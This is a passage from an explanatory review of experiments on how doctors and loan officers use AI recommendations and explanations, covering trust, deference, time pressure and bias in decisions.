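A doctor who already has a firm diagnosis in mind can check the AI's reasons against it, but can also dismiss good advice, as the tutors did. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of the field, finds that more experienced clinicians tend to trust AI less. Their lower trust makes sense on average, because they have less to gain from AI, but individual clinicians often could not tell right recommendations from wrong ones.

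Physicians also have to form their own view before seeing the AI's reasons if that view is to protect them from deferring to the AI. When Xu and colleagues showed physicians the AI's written reasons before they diagnosed, the share of deferential physicians was 19 percentage points higher than when they diagnosed first. However, the order did not affect final accuracy across all cases.

Time pressure is the least studied of the three. Prinster and colleagues' boxes saved about four seconds per X-ray, while explanations added about five seconds to each of the tutors' judgments. Both teams note that real work can be more rushed than their online tasks. Under pressure, radiologists might welcome a box because it speeds up agreement, but that faster agreement is also what makes it risky.

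### From written cases to real work

All the clinical experiments above used written cases or stored images, and no patient depended on the answers. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* describes a more realistic experiment, in which intensive-care doctors examined a mannequin while an experimenter playing a nurse asked them for a prescription. Some of the AI's recommendations were unsafe. Studies closer to practice are often too small to be conclusive. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), clinicians valued the explanations highly, but the researchers could compare accuracy for only eight of them. Their accuracy rose by 10 points with AI, which was not a statistically significant difference (p = 0.619).

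Better field evidence comes from lending. In *1 + 1 > 2?* (2025), Lu and Zhang report an experiment that varied how much information evaluators at a large Asian microloan company had about applicants and whether they saw machine explanations. Evaluators made better decisions only when they had both a large amount of information and explanations. The combination also reduced gender bias, apparently because it led evaluators to rethink cases and notice connections in the data that they had missed.

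This is a reason not to shorten the file when shortening the explanation. But the experiment varied the amount of information behind the decision, not the number of factors in the explanation, so it doesn't show that an explanation with four factors is better than one with two.

Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a related field experiment by Lu, which found that loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when the lender encouraged them to question the AI's recommendations instead of accepting them automatically. This encouragement is much easier to provide than a new explanation method, and a bank could test it alongside one.

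Which factors an explanation shows can also change what decision-makers try to achieve. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, participants acted as loan officers and decided on real loans of $10,000. When the explanation showed that the AI penalised non-White or female borrowers, they were more likely to override its profit-maximising advice. When their pay depended on repayment, they still asked for predictions but avoided explanations, though less so if the explanations hid the borrowers' demographics.

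Leaving race and gender out of the display might therefore lead more officers to read it but also remove their reason to object. If the bank counts every rejected recommendation that would have made money as an error, that display will appear to be an improvement in the bank's trial.
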